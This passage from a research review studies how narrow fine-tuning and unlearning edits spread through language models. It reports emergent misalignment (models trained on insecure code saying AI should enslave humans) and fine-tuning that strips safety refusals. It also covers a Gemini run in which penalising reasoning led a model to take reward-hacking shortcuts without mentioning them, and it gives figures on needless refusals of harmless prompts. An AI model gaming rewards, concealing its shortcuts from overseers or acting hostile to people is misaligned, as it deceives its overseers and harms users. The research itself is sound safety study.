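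RMU pushes the activations on hazardous text in a random direction, possibly into regions that later layers have never had to process. Ling and colleagues' method, RA² (retain-anchored attraction), instead pulls each activation towards the most similar activations from ordinary text, while a second penalty keeps the model's response to ordinary text the same.

They tested how much the direction mattered by reversing the pull and keeping the rest of the method the same. The table gives accuracy for Zephyr-7B.

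| Direction | Hazardous biology | MMLU | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards ordinary activations | 29.3% | 56.6% | 43.0% |
| Away from them | 29.5% | 57.1% | 24.0% |

The two versions removed equal amounts of hazardous biology knowledge and had almost the same MMLU score, but one did far better on harmless questions that followed hazardous text. Similarity to the target cannot explain this difference, because the model, forget set and questions were the same. Collateral damage therefore also depends on how the edit changes the target's representation, particularly whether later layers can still use the result. The benefit was smaller on Qwen3-8B, where RA² scored 50.6% on the questions that followed a WMDP question, compared with 44.5% for RMU and 73.0% for the unedited model.

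### The return of removed knowledge

Knowledge that a model seems to have lost can return after further training, as the savings in small networks would predict. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that further training undid much of the effect of NPO unlearning of hazardous biology. Measuring how much of this recovery reflects a surviving trace would require a comparison with a model trained on filtered data, like the comparison in *Beyond Data Filtering*.

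Edits that cause less collateral damage may last longer. Over 50 runs, Sondej and Yang found that further training usually reversed the part of the unlearning that had worsened general performance, while the part achieved without measurable damage lasted. They explain this by arguing that damaging edits mostly disrupt shared representations, which later training can repair, and leave the specific knowledge intact. If they are right, reducing collateral damage will also make an edit more durable. Ronchetti also found no recovery after further training, but this is weak evidence because the method had removed only about one percentage point of accuracy.

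## Edits to safety behaviour

A factual edit gives one key a new value. An edit to a behaviour, such as refusing, admitting a fault or avoiding harm, makes the same kind of change for many keys at once, so it should spread further than a fact does. Suppose that any two prompts in a linear memory have an overlap of 0.05. Changing the output for one prompt by 1 shifts the output for every other prompt by only 0.05. If a developer trains the memory to make that change for 100 prompts, the smallest weight change that fits all of them shifts an untrained prompt by

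100 × 0.05 / (1 + 99 × 0.05) = 0.84

In a mixed series of 100 facts, with changes of random sign, the typical shift would be only about 0.08. The developer can limit the spread of safety edits by also training on prompts whose output should stay the same, but with 100 such prompts the edits still cause a shift of 0.46.

### Refusals in one area and six others

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of spread in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*. They trained two models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, to stop refusing requests in one area, then tested how often the models still refused in six others. The seven areas were cybersecurity, safety, toxicity, bias, sensitive content, medical and legal advice, and privacy. "Safety" here means harmful requests from public benchmarks that GPT-3.5 had sorted under that heading.

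The cybersecurity edit spread little to other areas. It cut Mistral's refusals on cybersecurity from 67% to 6%, and the only large drop elsewhere was on safety, from 94% to 64%. Qwen's refusals on cybersecurity fell from 93% to 10%, and the largest drop elsewhere was 10 points, on sensitive content. Across the six other areas, refusals fell by an average of 6 points for Mistral and 4 for Qwen.

The safety edit did far more damage, with average losses of 29 and 32 points. The table gives refusal rates before the edit, after it, and after a version with a retain set. The last row covers harmless prompts, which a model should answer.

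| Area | Mistral before | After edit | With retain set | Qwen before | After edit | With retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (target) | 94.0% | 36.6% | 40.9% | 98.0% | 18.3% | 16.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0% | 10.0% | 69.5% | 93.0% | 13.0% | 55.0% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 39.5% | 56.5% | 100% | 62.0% | 70.0% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 96.5% | 94.0% | 100% | 71.0% | 83.0% |
| Medical and legal | 45.8% | 16.7% | 26.0% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 37.5% |
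| Privacy | 28.0% | 9.5% | 18.0% | 32.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Sensitive content | 22.8% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 35.0% | 7.0% | 12.3% |
| Harmless prompts | 42.0% | 34.5% | 38.0% | 51.5% | 10.5% | 18.0% |

Qwen's MMLU score fell by only 0.2 points, although its refusals on cybersecurity had dropped by 80 points. The loss was small partly because Mushtaq and colleagues kept only versions whose score on a sample of MMLU subjects had fallen by less than 3%. Still, the result shows that an exam average is a poor measure of safety behaviour. Mushtaq and colleagues also tracked how far Qwen's probabilities for the first word of its reply moved from the original model's. In areas other than cybersecurity, this shift grew as training went on, as one would expect if damage grows with the size of the change.

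Mushtaq and colleagues added a retain set of proper refusals from the other areas and ordinary harmless requests to contain the spread. This reduced the average loss from 29 to 10 points in Mistral and from 32 to 20 in Qwen. Recovery was complete for cybersecurity in Mistral but poor for bias in both models. Since the retain set covered the same areas as the tests, the experiment doesn't show whether rehearsing refusals in one area protects them in another.

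### Bad examples and broadly bad conduct

A model that has lost its refusals does harm only when someone asks for something harmful. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), writing in *Nature*, describe a more surprising kind of spread, which they call emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers all contained undisclosed security flaws. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans.

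On a set of selected questions, the trained model gave misaligned answers, meaning answers harmful or hostile to human interests, 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues used another language model to judge the answers and discarded incoherent ones.

Betley and colleagues did not see the effect when they trained models on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. They infer that the intent implied by the examples matters more than their content. The overlap formula suggests that the result could instead depend on how much training has to change the model. A model will probably write flawed code for a class without much training, so those examples require only a small change, whereas planting a flaw in secret requires a large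 one. The classroom control probably altered the size of the change as well as the implied intent, so it can't separate the two explanations.

Another control shows that misconduct and compliance with harmful requests can occur separately. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned, while models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicit harmful requests. Safety behaviour therefore can't lie on a single scale from good to bad, with every edit moving the whole model up or down. The term "emergent misalignment" also covers two different things, because Mushtaq and colleagues use it for their own results, although they measured refusals rather than misconduct.

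Betley and colleagues also looked for a point where a developer could stop training and keep only the narrow skill. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in misalignment after about 40 steps. Their coding had diverged earlier, but the ability to write insecure code was still improving after step 40, so stopping early would not cleanly separate the skill from the misalignment. Training on insecure code also produced misalignment in a version of the model that had received no safety training, so the effect cannot depend on a flaw in that training.

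### Is there one direction for bad conduct?

If many kinds of bad conduct depend on one internal direction, training that strengthens that direction in one setting would strengthen it in all settings. Several groups proposed versions of this idea in 2025. Miles Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature that grew stronger when they trained models on insecure code and became active on unrelated questions. Anna Soligo and colleagues extracted a direction from each of several models trained on different kinds of harmful advice. The directions were very similar, with most cosine similarities above 0.8, and removing one model's direction from another reduced the second model's misconduct.

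Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, extended the search from directions to parts of the network. They trained three copies of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. Each layer's attention consists of parallel units called heads. Haseeb and Tahir copied the output of one head at a time from a trained model into the original and measured how far this moved the original towards misconduct. Three of the five most influential heads were the same in all three models.

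They then had the trained models answer questions with the outputs of the top five heads replaced by those from the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. Replacing the outputs of random heads in the same layers made little difference, except in the medical model, where the rate fell to 33.5%. Moving the outputs of the three shared heads from one trained model to another restored, on average, 59% to 119% of the effect that the second model's own heads had on its preference for bad answers.

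This is causal evidence for shared machinery, although the test used only nine prompts. The three models were also already similar, because they came from the same original model and all learned to give bad advice. The sample answers that defined misconduct for all three came from the medical model.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested less similar training sets and found no direction common to all of them. In Olmo, a model with 32 billion weights, the directions for bad medical and financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the direction for insecure code raised them to 15.3%.

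The format of the training data may explain much of this. Li and colleagues rewrote some datasets so that the same content appeared either as advice or as code. In Qwen, the direction for medical advice had a cosine of 0.80 with the direction for odd aesthetic preferences when those preferences were expressed in conversation, but −0.12 when they appeared as code. Training sets thus seem to share a direction when they resemble each other, as Haseeb and Tahir's three sets do.

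Li and colleagues also argue against the idea that training gives the model an evil persona. After training on bad examples, models gave harmful answers consistently more often on prompts that resembled the training data. Models without this training did not show the same consistent pattern when told to act evil. But an instructed persona applies to the whole conversation, whereas a trained one might appear only when a prompt resembles the training examples. The comparison is therefore evidence against a general switch to an evil character, but it does not rule out a more selective one.

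Linear memory could explain broad misalignment without assuming a persona. In the two-key example, changing the first item while leaving the second unchanged required a larger weight change than letting the edit spread. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. If narrow learning also requires larger weight changes in a transformer, ordinary training will tend to find the broad solution first.

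### Does overlap predict the spread?

Mushtaq and colleagues measured overlap in Mistral before it was edited. They took 200 prompts from each area, found the main direction of each area's activations in the fifth layer, and compared it with the activations for the other areas. The cybersecurity direction was most similar to the safety activations, and the safety direction was similar to the activations for all the other areas. Mistral lost refusals in the same pattern after the edits. The researchers took the layer from earlier research on refusals, which reduces the risk that they picked the one that best fitted their results.

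The evidence is still thin, with only two edits to one model and no correlation coefficient. In Qwen, the cybersecurity edit damaged refusals on sensitive content slightly more than those on safety. The safety edit may also have spread widely because its training prompts were more varied, or because GPT-3.5 had miscategorised some prompts. Mistral originally refused fewer than half the prompts on medical and legal advice, privacy and sensitive content, so these refusals had less room to fall, regardless of overlap. We think overlap fits the results, but Mushtaq and colleagues didn't use it to forecast the loss in each area.

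Li and colleagues came much closer to a forecast. For each of 12 combinations of model and training set, they recorded the model's activations before training, on both the training prompts and 822 varied test prompts. They then measured each test prompt's distance from the average training prompt as 1 minus the cosine similarity. After training, the models tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Before training the correlation was only −0.07, so the nearby prompts weren't simply ones that already got harmful answers.

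Two choices make the correlation look stronger than it would be for single prompts. Li and colleagues averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which removes much of the noise, and they reported the best layer for each combination, although many other layers showed the same trend. Open-endedness may also explain part of the correlation, because open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the three sets of bad advice and give a model more room to misbehave. Open-ended prompts didn't tend to lie closer to insecure code, but distance predicted harm there too.

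Experiments on format strengthen the case because they directly change how similar the training data and the test are. When Betley and colleagues asked the models trained on insecure code to answer as a Python string, the rate of misaligned answers rose. Some models that had seemed unaffected then gave misaligned answers too. Li and colleagues changed the training data instead. Datasets in code format produced 52.5% less misconduct on average than datasets with the same content written as advice, which is closer to the ordinary questions in the test.

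Distance did not predict the effect of small wording changes. When Li and colleagues paraphrased a question or appended random tokens, the correlation between distance and harm ranged from −0.23 to 0.07. Yet among versions of the same question with different random endings, the harm score varied by 51 to 74 points out of 100. A fitted direction predicted the variation better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75, but Li and colleagues fitted it to the trained model's own harm scores, so a developer could use it to choose further tests after an edit but not to forecast the edit's effects. Overlap can therefore indicate which subjects are at risk, but testers still need to try several wordings of each question.

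Similarity of subject matter can also mislead. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code and then wrote lists of numbers. The researchers removed every list containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, but training another model on the remaining lists could still make it misaligned. Ans and Rousset had seen something similar in small networks, where pseudo-items passed on associations that were not visible in any single item. The numbers and the harmful answers may overlap inside the model, but nobody could have guessed this from their topics. Citing that overlap helps explain the result only if someone measures it before training.

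### Useful spread and needless refusals

The same mechanism should let good behaviour spread. Wang and colleagues gave misaligned models a little further training on harmless examples, and misconduct fell considerably, even when the examples came from a narrow task in a different domain. They also mixed good code into the insecure code and found that misalignment appeared only if at least 75% of the examples were insecure. In a linear memory with many examples, the spread would fall roughly in proportion to the share of bad ones, without a cutoff. A cutoff could arise because a small shift towards the harmful answer still leaves the harmless one more likely.

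Quick recovery may be less impressive than it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a small number of good examples at first seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately. This was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers evened out the lengths but kept the meaning, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper does not rule out the spread of good conduct, but any claim that it spreads needs a control for such surface features.

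Researchers have looked harder for harmful spread than for useful spread, which common tests would often miss. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers before training, so the version that Betley and colleagues trained on secure code could not give fewer. A better test would start with a model that has several faults, train it to correct one, and check whether the others improve.

Refusals also spread to questions a model should answer, as when the model trained to refuse hazardous biology questions also refused ordinary virology ones. Mushtaq and colleagues saw the reverse in Qwen. When it learned to refuse fewer safety requests, its refusals of harmless prompts also fell, from 51.5% to 10.5%. The starting figure is surprisingly high for harmless prompts, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a drop makes sense if proper and needless refusals share a representation. The retain set then restored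 some refusals of both kinds, raising needless ones to 18%.

The two kinds of refusal don't always rise together. With another training method and a similar retain set, Mistral's refusal rate for cybersecurity requests rose from 67% to 99%, while its rate of needless refusals fell from 42% to 11.5%. That retain set included both refusals and harmless requests with normal answers. In a linear memory, training on such contrasting examples would also adjust the weights to rely on the features that distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one that resembles it.

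### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

A change in behaviour outside the intended target isn't always interference. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google that involved reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly was accidentally also applied to the reasoning the model writes before its answer.

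Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small run that did not contribute to any released model. In that run, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

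If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, and those it acknowledged would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model would then have written much less about its shortcuts while still mentioning most of them at least once.

If interference were the cause, training against shortcuts would have disturbed a separate habit of being open about them. The accident allows a simpler explanation, which is that training favoured silence directly. A model that took a shortcut risked the penalty if it mentioned the shortcut, and could avoid the penalty and keep the reward if it didn't. Training would therefore have favoured silence even if openness and shortcuts had no overlap. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts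 stayed roughly constant. This supports the simpler explanation, because general interference from training against shortcuts should have reduced openness in that run too.

Reward and interference may still have acted together. After the penalty trained the model not to disclose shortcuts, overlap could have spread the habit to other things it should disclose, such as doubts about an answer. Testing this would require tasks on which training never rewarded silence. If the model also disclosed less on those tasks, reward alone could not explain the change. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This could help distinguish a habit that training rewarded from one that spread through shared weights.
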